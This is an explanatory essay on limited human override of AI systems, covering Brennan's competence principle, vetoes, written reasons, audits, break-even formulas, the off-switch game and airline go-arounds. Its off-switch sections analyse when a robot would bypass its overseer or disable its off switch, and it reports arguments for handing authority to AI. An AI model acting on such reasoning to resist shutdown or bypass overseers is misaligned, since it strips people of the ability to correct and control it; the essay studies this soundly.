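# Limited human override of better-performing AI: vetoes, written reasons and audits

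## The competence principle and the objection to human override

Human override is a decision by a person that replaces or blocks what a machine recommends or is about to do. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high computed risk score overrides the score, and a pilot who switches off an autopilot overrides the autopilot. Legislators treat this power as a basic safeguard for artificial intelligence. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux (2023) sets out the usual reasons for oversight in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, a study of the draft act. Human overseers should make a system safer and more accurate, and their presence should protect accountability, dignity and autonomy.

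It is doubtful that human oversight makes decisions more accurate once a system decides better than its overseers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note the irony that developers often build AI systems to outdo human experts, who then end up overseeing them. If the experts' interventions make decisions worse, and those decisions deprive people of liberty or property, the people affected have a complaint. According to the competence objection, letting people overrule a better-performing AI is unjust because it violates the competence principle, a claim by the political philosopher Jason Brennan about who may exercise power over others, and how.

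### Brennan's principle and the three juries

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, wrote about voters, not machines. He argued that universal suffrage is unjust, and that a moderate epistocracy, in which only citizens with sufficient political competence may vote, would be less unjust. His argument starts with three juries that convict defendants in criminal trials. An ignorant jury pays no attention to the evidence. An irrational jury follows some of the evidence but decides by wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. A morally unreasonable jury of Christians convicts a man for being a Muslim. In each case the jurors later admit how they reached the verdict, or other strong evidence reveals it.

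Brennan holds that these defendants have no duty to accept the verdict and that a government would act unjustly by knowingly enforcing it. He generalises this into the competence principle, which says it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through "decisions made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable deliberative body". The principle also covers decisions made "in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way", whoever makes them.

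The principle has three parts, and an arrangement for human override can satisfy one while failing another. One part limits the principle's scope to decisions that have grave consequences and that someone imposes by force. Brennan applies it to police officers, bureaucrats, judges and politicians as well as jurors, because citizens cannot opt out of their decisions. In one of his examples, a physician chooses a drug for a patient's bronchitis by consulting a witch doctor, who finds the drug's name in the letters of some alphabet soup. The physician does wrong even if the drug happens to be the right one, and Brennan adds that the practice would be intolerable if the physician could also force the patient to take it. Doctors and pilots normally lack that kind of power, so the principle applies to them only by analogy, through the underlying idea that nobody should expose others to undue risk.

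The competence principle also applies to the people who decide. Someone of sufficiently bad judgement or character should not sit on a jury, even though they may decide some cases well.

The remaining part concerns each single decision, so a good average does not excuse a bad one. Brennan imagines a panel of jurors who decide many cases carefully and then convict one defendant irrationally. The state cannot answer this defendant by pointing to the panel's good work in other trials, because his life and freedom are at stake in this one.

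The competence principle concerns how people make a decision, regardless of whether it turns out right. Jurors violate the principle if they convict a guilty man because of a conspiracy theory, but not if they weigh the evidence carefully and reach the wrong verdict. This matters for human override because most of the available evidence about overrides concerns their results.

### From juries to overseers

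Applied to an official who supervises an AI system, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some decisions that AI systems now inform, such as whether to detain a defendant, take away liberty or property by force. The competence principle covers them.
2. In some of these tasks the system decides more accurately than the official.
3. An official who may override has the last word, so the official's judgement settles every case in which the two disagree.
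4. The official cannot reliably tell which of the system's answers are wrong.
5. An official who overrules the system therefore swaps a more reliable method for a less reliable one, at someone else's expense.
6. To decide in that way is to decide incompetently, and a rule that permits it is unjust.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A system can be better on average while the official is better in exactly the cases she overturns. She may know, for instance, that a defendant has just suffered a stroke, which the system's data do not record. If she tends to disagree where the system fails, her power to overrule it improves the outcome, even though she would do worse than the system if she decided every case.

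Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people lack this skill. He says that those who work with decision-support systems perceive difficult cases as easy. They therefore see little need for advice, and follow the AI least when its advice would help them most. This weakness is metacognitive, meaning that people misjudge their own judgement. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who recognise it should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast, and that third parties are permitted to make the commitment for them if they fail to do so. This permission goes beyond personal prudence, because it would let a legislature or an employer remove the power to override from people who want to keep it. The argument also fits Brennan's insistence on the single decision, because an able and honest official who mistakes a hard case for an easy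 one may still decide it without adequate care.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people catch the errors of a recommendation they supervise. The 292 participants, mostly students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. They saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's favourite subject and the family's socio-economic status. They could take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both sources missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation became the final prediction, while the other 184 could adjust it as they liked. The data date from 2021, and the model was much simpler than modern AI.

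Predictions missed the true rank by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants delegated and by 18.0 when they could adjust the recommendations. The difference is small, but a safeguard should reduce errors. More troubling, participants adjusted the worst recommendations slightly less often than the rest. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made adjustments, they moved the recommendations with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Yet participants who could adjust were more confident in their predictions than those who could not (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale).

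These results support Himmelreich only in part. He describes people who reject good advice in hard cases, whereas these participants changed the worst advice slightly less often than the rest, and by smaller amounts. In both cases people misjudge when to override, which is all the objection requires. But these participants were poorly placed to judge well, because they had no training, no feedback and no information that the model lacked, and the recommendation was already in the answer box when they began. People agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses as anchoring bias.

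Experienced officials sometimes do better. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews several field studies of statistical risk scores, again an older kind of tool. In one, staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline departed from the tool's recommendation more often when the score on their screen was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. In another, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. By contrast, a study of a bail reform in Kentucky found that judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which recalls Brennan's morally unreasonable jury more than his ignorant one. Officials'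 ability to pick the right cases evidently varies between workplaces, so the fourth step has to be established separately for each.

### A minimum standard or the best available decider

An official who chooses badly which of the AI's decisions to override performs worse than the AI, but it takes a further argument to show that she is incompetent. How much more argument is needed depends on what the competence principle requires. On a threshold reading, it sets a minimum standard, and anyone who meets it may decide, even if another person or a machine would decide better. On a best-decider reading, people who face a coercive decision are entitled to the most competent decider available.

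Brennan's text favours the threshold. He was answering David Estlund, a democratic theorist who had warned against an "expert/boss fallacy", the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule. A nutritionist may know which diet would be good for someone but still has no right to impose it. Brennan agrees, and replies that his principle only disqualifies incompetent people from being bosses. It leaves open who should be the boss, or whether there should be one. By the same reasoning, being more accurate than an official does not by itself entitle an AI system to the final decision or disqualify the official from making it. The threshold is not trivially low, however. Estlund would accept democratic decisions as authoritative if they are better than random, but Brennan thinks that is not enough.

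Sterz and colleagues offer an account of effective oversight that could serve as such a minimum. An overseer needs the causal power to change what the system does or brings about, which she lacks if her stop button doesn't work. She needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient but not perfect knowledge of the risk and how to avert it. She needs self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. This condition is not met if supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. She also needs fitting intentions. None of these conditions depends on how she compares with the machine. The draft AI Act similarly called for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority but, as Laux points out, did not specify which qualifications those were. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, governance frameworks also contain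 little on whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point. This is a serious gap for a principle that judges decisions one at a time.

The best-decider reading draws support from a separate debate among lawyers over whether people have a right to a human decision. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for such a right and found each inadequate. He concluded that people are due a better decision, whether by a human or a machine. Cary Coglianese endorses that conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). On this view, the remedy for a flawed algorithmic tool is a better tool, not review by an even less reliable person. Huq concedes that machines may be unable to match people at fundamental value choices. Cox (2026) calls this line of thought the Better Decision Argument and reports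 that its supporters think it has deflated most of the principles favoring human decisions. Some of this reasoning appeared in the drafting of the AI Act, when the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where doing so would increase risks or harm performance. Anyone who reads the competence principle this way must condemn every override power that lowers accuracy, however able the official.

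The two readings are closer than they first appear, because Brennan bases his principle on the injustice of exposing people to undue risk. Whether a risk is undue depends partly on how easily one could avoid it. A surgeon who was competent by the standards of 1950 would be negligent if she worked the same way today. An official who knows that a system has the better record, and overrules it on a hunch, exposes another person's liberty to a risk she could easily have avoided. She runs no undue risk if she has a definite reason to think that the system has missed something. Better machines therefore raise the standard that each override must meet, but they do not disqualify officials from overriding. On this view, the objection succeeds against overrides that lack a good reason, but the power to override can still be justified if some arrangement keeps such overrides rare.

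*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) suggests a different reply. Donahue considers rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, singly or together, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. His own objection is that a people under such rule would have no adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Self-rule would then have a value apart from competence, however good the machines became. Someone who accepts this can defend human control while admitting that it produces worse decisions. The reply suits legislatures better than overseers, though. Donahue is concerned with the achievements of peoples, as opposed to individuals, and one official who overturns one recommendation is hardly a people governing itself. A defendant who goes to jail because of that official's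 mistake might also ask why he should suffer for the sake of everyone else's moral record.

### Four ways to narrow the power

People who accept the competence principle but still want humans in control can try to limit what an overseer may do. Four designs are common in practice and are often combined.

A veto-only right lets its holder stop an action but not choose or order a different one. An official with a veto over arrests, for example, can block an arrest but cannot order one. This design is meant to satisfy the competence principle by keeping the official outside its scope. If she can only prevent the use of force, she deprives nobody of liberty by force, so perhaps she needs to meet no standard of competence. (Brennan has proposed an epistocratic council that could strike laws down but not make them.) She can still err through a wrongful veto, which blocks a right action, or a missed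 veto, which fails to stop a wrong one. It is also doubtful that vetoes always fall outside the principle's scope, because an official who blocks a grant of asylum or a prisoner's release changes someone's life prospects as much as one who orders a detention.

A justification requirement targets individual decisions by obliging whoever overrules the AI to record a reason that others can read. Brennan's principle bars the enforcement of decisions that people know to be incompetent, and his hypothetical jurors admit how they reached their verdicts. Real officials seldom do, so a written reason supplies some of the missing evidence. Having to write one may also stop an official who finds she has no reason to give. Laux includes justification among six principles for building distrust of overseers into institutions, on the model of democratic government. The requirement is stricter than what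 the law requires for much other state action. Huq, quoted in The Regulatory Review, observes that street stops typically come with no explicit justification. However, someone who overrules the AI on a hunch can still write a plausible reason afterwards.

An override audit checks afterwards whether overrides led to better results than the machine's choices would have. Over many cases, it can show which people override competently, and an institution can then retrain the others or take away their power to override. Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision while it is being made, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards and can only correct it. Auditors are second-degree overseers, and he warns that they too may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An audit also measures results, while the competence principle concerns methods. A run of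 bad results is evidence of a bad method, but one bad result proves very little.

A constrained override is a right to overrule only under certain conditions, such as a narrow list of permitted grounds, a quota or a second person's agreement. The condition determines which part of the competence principle the override serves. A list of grounds checks each decision, and a second signature protects against one unfit person. That protection is imperfect, since Brennan holds that a jury that turns out to contain rabid racists loses its authority even if its other members are reasonable. A quota checks neither the person nor the decision. It can only encourage officials to save their overrides for the cases in which they feel surest. That helps only if their confidence is a good guide, which Himmelreich denies.

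### Override precision and the one-half rule

An audit can measure override precision, which is the share of overrides in which the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person overrides 100 of the answers, and the AI was wrong in 30 of those, so her override precision is 30%.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person lets the answer stand | 830 | 70 | 900 |
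| Person overrides | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A human reviewer then overrides 100 of the answers, reversing each one. If 30 of those were wrong and 70 were right, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 70 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of answers that the person overrides, and *p* her override precision. Each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken override removes one, so the final accuracy is

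*a* + *rp* − *r*(1 − *p*) = *a* + *r*(2*p* − 1).

The last term is positive only when *p* is greater than one half. So if both kinds of error do equal harm, overrides help only when the machine was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point changes.

The person in the example finds the AI's errors at three times the rate of chance, but her overrides still do harm because errors are rare. Had she picked 100 answers at random, about 10 would have been wrong, and accuracy would have fallen to about 82%. She overrides 30% of the AI's wrong answers and about 8% of its right ones, a ratio of a little under four to one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so she would need a ratio above nine to one to improve accuracy. With a system that is right 99% of the time, she would need a ratio above 99 to one.

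As machines improve, there are fewer errors for human overrides to correct. A system with 99% accuracy makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Someone who caught all 10 would still have to override fewer than 20 answers in total to reduce the total number of errors. Institutions therefore have some reason to track how often people override the system, as well as how accurately they do so.

The threshold of one half also assumes only two possible answers. With more than two, a person can rightly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. If her replacement is right only half the time when the AI was wrong, she needs a precision of two thirds to break even. Precision also ignores the AI's errors that nobody overrides, so an audit has to count those too. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a person who overrides it once, correctly, has a precision of 100% but leaves 99 errors in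 place. In many settings, the auditor also cannot easily learn whether the AI was wrong, a problem researchers have had to work around when studying bail judges.

Good override precision does not fully satisfy the competence principle. An official with an override precision of 60% improves the system's accuracy, but in four of every ten overrides she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who loses his liberty in one of those four is in the same position as Brennan's defendant, whose verdict could not be justified by the jury's record in other trials. Whether he has been wronged depends on what the official knew and how she reasoned in his case, and her precision does not measure either.

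## Why a right to stop might require less competence

The one-half rule applies to an official who can replace the machine's answer with her own, and whose two kinds of mistake do equal harm. A veto-only right changes both conditions, because its holder cannot substitute her own answer, and stopping a good action may do less harm than letting a bad one through. Defenders of such a right can therefore argue that its holder needs less competence than an official who decides freely. Noticing a harm may also be easier than choosing the best action, and a veto usually imposes nothing on anyone by force.

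### Whether a veto uses force

Suppose an AI system recommends that the police arrest a man, and an officer blocks the arrest on a whim. She has decided incompetently, but the man keeps his liberty and has nothing to complain about. The competence principle covers decisions that people impose by force, and the officer has prevented force. Brennan's wider argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* supports the same conclusion. He holds that people have a basic right to decide for themselves but no basic right to decide for others, so even a single voter's tiny share of power over others needs a justification. An officer who can only stop the state from acting against people has very little power over them.

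This reasoning works only if the blocked action is a use of force. A veto preserves the status quo, which may already be coercive, as when an official blocks a prisoner's release or an assembly blocks the repeal of a criminal law that the police enforce. The prisoner and anyone punished under that law then have the same complaint as Brennan's defendant.

Missed vetoes raise a different problem. An officer who carelessly lets a wrongful arrest go ahead might say that the AI system made the decision and she merely failed to stop it. Brennan rejects a similar excuse for voters, that one vote almost never changes an election. He replies that a voter still has a status because the law authorises her to make fundamental decisions together with others. By the same reasoning, the officer took part in the arrest. However, the arrested man is no worse off than if she had no veto, unless the police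 relaxed other checks because they relied on hers. His complaint is mainly about the system's decision, and taking away the officer's veto would not remedy it.

### The epistocratic council

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan proposed an epistocratic council, which could block laws but not make them. Vandamme's *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (2019) treats it as the most plausible rival to ordinary democratic institutions. Any citizen could join by passing a rigorous competency exam, and the whole population could vote on which competencies the exam should test. Brennan trusts voters with that task because he thinks it is much easier to say what makes someone an expert than to pick out the best experts. He also likens the council to a constitutional court, and argues that people who let judges strike down laws have good reason to accept the council too.

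Members of Brennan's council should be more competent than the voters and legislators they check, whereas an official who vetoes a better-performing AI is less competent than the system. The council is therefore weaker support for veto-only rights than it first appears. Brennan evidently finds a power to block easier to defend than a power to rule, but he would still make its holders sit an exam, which would be pointless if blocking took no competence.

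Vandamme argues that even a veto carries risks of bias and misrule. Some misrule would be voluntary, because council members who answer to no electorate could advance their own interests, and lobbyists would have good reason to court them. Brennan proposes a large council, where a single vote rarely decides anything and members therefore have little to gain by voting selfishly. Vandamme replies that involuntary misrule would remain. Members who sincerely seek the common good may still not know what it is like to be an immigrant or a poor worker, and everyone has stereotypes that affect their judgement without their noticing. People who have passed the same exam are also likely to resemble one another, so their blind spots would not cancel out. Elections and parties at least carry some information from the public to its rulers. Vandamme would accept a council that writes reports and recommendations,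 but opposes giving it "decision-making or vetoing power".

He also doubts the comparison with judges. A constitutional court must justify its rulings by appeal to rights that several generations have debated and revised, while council members could block any law simply because they claimed to know better.

A review of *Against Democracy* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, raises the simpler objection that knowing more than other people does not mean knowing what is good for them. The reviewer concedes that this would not matter if rule by the knowledgeable led to a minimal state. A body that can only block laws would not necessarily have that effect, because it could also block repeals.

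Much of this criticism also applies to officials who supervise AI. A single overseer, whom an employer appoints and no electorate can remove, has the same blind spots as a council member and fewer colleagues to correct them. Vandamme's contrast with judges suggests one remedy, limiting vetoes to a fixed list of grounds. But his argument also gives some support to human vetoes, because he values public control as a protection against the biases of better-informed people. Vetoes could offer similar protection against an AI system that performs well on average but does not properly account for how its decisions affect some group. This is a much stronger reason to give vetoes to representatives of those affected than to whichever official is on duty.

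### Noticing a harm

A doctor choosing among ten drugs has to compare all ten, but she can reject one of them just by knowing that the patient is fatally allergic to it. Vandamme similarly describes constitutional judges as no better than the people at ruling, but says they should be better at detecting violations of rights. If detection is easier than ruling, an official who isn't competent to make a decision could still be competent to veto it.

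A veto-holder also doesn't have to find a better option, so she needs less precision than an official who must pick a replacement from several. This advantage disappears when there are only two options. For example, vetoing a detention amounts to ordering a release.

Harms are easy to detect only when they are conspicuous. A person can see that a proposed command would delete a hospital's records, but to find a hidden flaw in a thousand lines of competent-looking software, she might need as much skill as the system that wrote them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) says that any arrangement for overriding a superintelligent AI must not require abilities that the people who hold the override lack. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Without that similarity, he expects several checks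 that normally work independently to weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. If he is right, adding audits may not make up for weak vetoes.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment showed that people do not always notice even a large error, although its participants had no information that the model lacked. Errors are probably easier to detect when the overseer has information the system lacks.

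### The break-even rule

A veto-holder will sometimes stop actions that were right. Whether her vetoes do good overall depends on how often this happens and how much each kind of case matters. Let *p* be her override precision, here the share of her vetoes that stop a harmful action. Let *L* be the loss that she prevents by stopping a harmful action, and *C* the cost of a wrongful veto. An average veto saves *pL* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Vetoes therefore help when

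*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a harmful act and a wrongful veto do equal damage, the threshold is one half, as before. If a harmful act does nine times as much damage as a wrongful veto, the threshold falls to 10%, and vetoes do more harm than good only if more than nine in ten are mistaken.

The overseer in the earlier example overrode 100 answers and was right about 30 of them. Suppose she vetoes 100 actions with the same precision, and each harmful act would do three times as much harm as a wrongful veto. If a wrongful veto counts as 1 unit of harm, her vetoes prevent 90 units and cause 70. They are a net benefit, even though the same precision lowered accuracy when she could reverse answers.

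The rate at which harmful actions come up matters as well. Let *b* be the share of the AI's actions that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops, and *f* the share of good actions that she stops. Out of many actions, her vetoes save *bhL* on average and cost (1 − *b*)*fC*, so they help when

*h*/*f* > [(1 − *b*)/*b*] × (*C*/*L*).

If one action in ten is harmful and a harmful action is as bad as a wrongful veto, this gives the same nine-to-one ratio as before. If a harmful action is five times as bad as a wrongful veto, a ratio above 1.8 to one is enough.

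The rule has a political weakness because people disagree about *L* and *C*. An institution that wants to keep its vetoes can defend almost any precision by assuming a large enough *L*. With a precision of 5%, it only has to claim that a harmful act is more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful veto. An audit is more convincing if the institution fixes *L* and *C* before it sees the results.

### The off-switch game

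*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known formal model of a veto-only right. It examines when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal normally has reason to resist, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in the model instead tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

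The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. It can take the action at once, without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which has value 0 in the model. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. She cannot order a different action.

Suppose a person never errs and allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets the benefit of every good action and avoids every bad one. It can never do better by bypassing her, and it does strictly better by waiting if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns from her decision whether the action is worth taking.

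The result depends on the person's judgement. In the paper's example, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving. More generally, a robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to keep the switch only if the person never errs. If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait grows with that uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track the action's value. The incentive shrinks as the action's expected value moves further from zero in either direction, because a mistaken correction then loses more value.

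*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the comparison to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action, the average value of a bad action, and the person's chances of judging a good action correctly and a bad action correctly.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. A robot that always acts gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Now suppose the robot first waits for a person to judge the action, and that person is right 70% of the time both when the action is good and when it is bad.

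| Action | Person's decision | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Allows it | 0.63 | +10 | +6.3 |
| Good | Vetoes it | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Allows it | 0.03 | −50 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Vetoes it | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | +4.8 |

The veto raises the average from 4 to 4.8, even though the robot's action is right 90% of the time and the person is right only 70% of the time. She vetoes 34% of actions, and about 21% of those vetoes (0.07/0.34) are correct. That is enough because *C* is 10 and *L* is 50, so her precision only has to exceed 10/60, or about 17%.

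If her error rate is *e*, the average value with a veto is 9(1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 9 − 14*e*. This exceeds 4 when *e* is below 5/14, or about 36%. Someone who tossed a coin would bring the average down to 2. So a veto-holder can be much less accurate than the machine, but she must still meet a minimum standard. That fits the threshold reading of the competence principle better than the best-decider reading.

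An overseer needs to be more accurate as the machine improves. If only 5% of actions are harmful, always acting yields an average of 7, while the same overseer, who is right 70% of the time, lowers it to 5.9. She would now need an error rate below about 21% to improve on always acting. An institution that introduced a veto for an early version of a system may therefore find that the same official, though no worse at her job, does net harm with a later version.

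These figures assume that the overseer is equally likely to misjudge good and harmful actions, but real people may not be. Someone who misses 60% of harmful actions but wrongly vetoes only 10% of good ones achieves 5.1, more than the 70% overseer. Someone who misses only 10% of harmful actions but wrongly vetoes half of the good ones achieves exactly 4, the same as having no veto. When most actions are good, wrongly vetoing too many of them can cancel out the benefit of catching nearly all the harmful ones.

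Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more favourably, that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *β* measures how erratic she is. With *β* at 10, she allows the good action about 73% of the time, much like the 70% overseer, but allows the harmful one less than 1% of the time. The average rises to about 6.5. Most of the improvement comes from the formula's assumption that harms are easy to notice. Whether overseers behave this way is an empirical question, and Sele and Chugunova's results are discouraging.

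The model also leaves out any harm from stopping. Setting the value of stopping to 0 is just a choice of scale if stopping always leads to the same outcome, but +10 and −50 must then be measured from that outcome. Suppose each stop does additional damage *S*. The 70% overseer stops 34% of actions, so her average falls to 4.8 − 0.34*S*. Her advantage disappears when *S* reaches about 2.4, less than a quarter of the value of a good action.

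A robot that decides for itself whether to wait may also misjudge how often it is wrong. Suppose that 10% of its actions are harmful but it believes that only 5% are. It calculates that acting alone yields 7 and waiting 5.9, so it bypasses the overseer, although the true figures are 4 and 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective, so making it doubt everything does not solve the problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is fallible, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will wait. A legislature or an employer therefore needs a way to compare the system's record with the overseer's that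 does not depend on the system's confidence.

The original model covers a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

### When stopping does harm

Vetoing an AI system's action can do more harm than allowing it. If the system is about to give an urgent drug, a wrongful veto may kill the patient, while an unnecessary dose may do little harm. If *C* is 50 and *L* is 10, the reverse of the worked case, the threshold rises from 17% to 83%. Even abandoning an aircraft's landing, which is about as close to a safe stop as aviation offers, carries risks. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Dario Amodei, chief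 executive of the AI company Anthropic, and others go further, holding that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

One reply is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a patient whom the system kills has a stronger complaint than one who dies because it did nothing. That would raise *L* relative to *C*. But an official who blocks a treatment that was about to begin stops a rescue rather than just failing to help, and many people would judge this almost as harshly as causing the death directly.

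A veto can also become a power to choose the outcome. Suppose a system ranks ten plans for closing schools and shows an official the next plan each time she rejects one, with no limit on rejections. If she knows which plan she wants, she can keep rejecting until it comes up. She is then choosing among ten plans, and needs the competence to do so. Developers can produce the same effect more slowly by retraining the system on the proposals she rejected. Rost, drawing on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, notes that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand. An institution can prevent officials from using vetoes to choose the outcome by ruling that nothing happens after a veto, or that someone else picks the alternative, but both rules may make each wrongful veto more harmful through inaction or delay.

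The hardest cases arise when stopping one party's defence exposes another. An AI system might protect a hospital's network by cutting off a computer that it identifies as the likely source of an attack. A supervisor who vetoes this imposes nothing on the computer's owner, who stays connected. But if the system was right, the consequences fall on the patients, who had no say in who guards the network. Brennan's principle is based on the wrong of exposing people to undue risk, so the patients can demand a careful decision just as the owner can. The C/(C + L) rule adds gains and losses together, so it does not show that they fall on different people.

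The same problem arises between states. In February 2026, according to Mills, Amodei said that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used such weapons first. If he is right, a human veto over one side's weapons could give the other side an advantage. But a wrongful attack can kill people who threatened nobody, so *L* is also very large, and no general rule settles how much competence the holder of such a veto needs.

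### How AI companies describe their power to halt

AI companies already keep the power to halt their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes several layers of protection that run from training to public release. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and applies further safeguards after release. Another OpenAI post, *Control Room*, describes a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that run models across the company's research infrastructure. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also designed it to stop model output if Control Room itself fails.

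A designer who makes a machine stop whenever its controls break is assuming, as in the off-switch game, that an unnecessary stop does little damage. The assumption is reasonable for research, where a job can usually restart the next day and the main loss is computing time. It would be much less reasonable for a model helping to run a hospital or a power grid.

Anthropic has published a constitution for how its model Claude should behave, and a spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The robot in Hadfield-Menell's off-switch game, by contrast, keeps its switch because it calculates that the person's decision is useful, and it would disable the switch if she were erratic enough. A model that has learned not to undermine oversight should leave the switch alone even when it calculates that acting would be better. That protects people from an overconfident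 system, but it also means accepting some vetoes that a well-calibrated system would correctly expect to be mistakes.

In late November 2026, a public dispute broke out over how much control people should keep. Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he expects people to keep control of many other decisions, including some that AI would make better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving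 up legitimacy or self-determination. Axios stood by its article. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argues that people should keep governing for reasons of legitimacy, so the competence objection does not decide the matter. For tasks, he accepts much more automation because it can save lives. He also names circumstances in which deployment may have to slow or stop, such as severe job losses or the use of AI to build its successors without adequate human supervision. OpenAI similarly says it will advocate compatible international approaches to preserving human control and to deciding when development should slow or stop. Vetoing a whole technology in this way takes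 far more judgement than spotting a fault in a single task.

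## Go-arounds: a junior pilot's power to stop a landing

At many airlines, either pilot can order the other to abandon a landing. This veto-only right lets a copilot overrule a captain with several times his experience. The case is useful because airlines have written down exactly when pilots should use the veto, and flight data show how often they do. However, the evidence comes from ordinary airline flying without modern AI, and the copilot is overruling another human.

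### How the veto works

During an approach, the crew lines the aircraft up with the runway, slows it and descends to land. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments. The approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, published criteria in 2000 that put this height at 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. By then, the wheels and flaps should be in position for landing, the speed should be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and the aircraft should be descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute.

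If the approach becomes unstable below that height, the crew should go around, which means adding power and climbing away. They can then try again or fly to another airport. The crew can still go around after the wheels touch the runway, until they deploy the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Investigation Report* on a 2020 crash in India describes the rules at Air India Express. Either pilot may call "go around", the other must then comply, and the airline does not punish go-arounds made in the interest of safety. Albright writes in *Go around nah it will be fine* that most airlines now preach this "no fault go around", though this is one aviation writer's impression and not a survey.

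The copilot's call can only lead to a go-around. He cannot use it to pick another runway or to land the aircraft himself, so he needs only enough skill to see that the approach has failed. If the captain ignores him, under the Air India Express rules the copilot must take the controls, but only to fly the go-around. Afterwards the captain again decides what to do.

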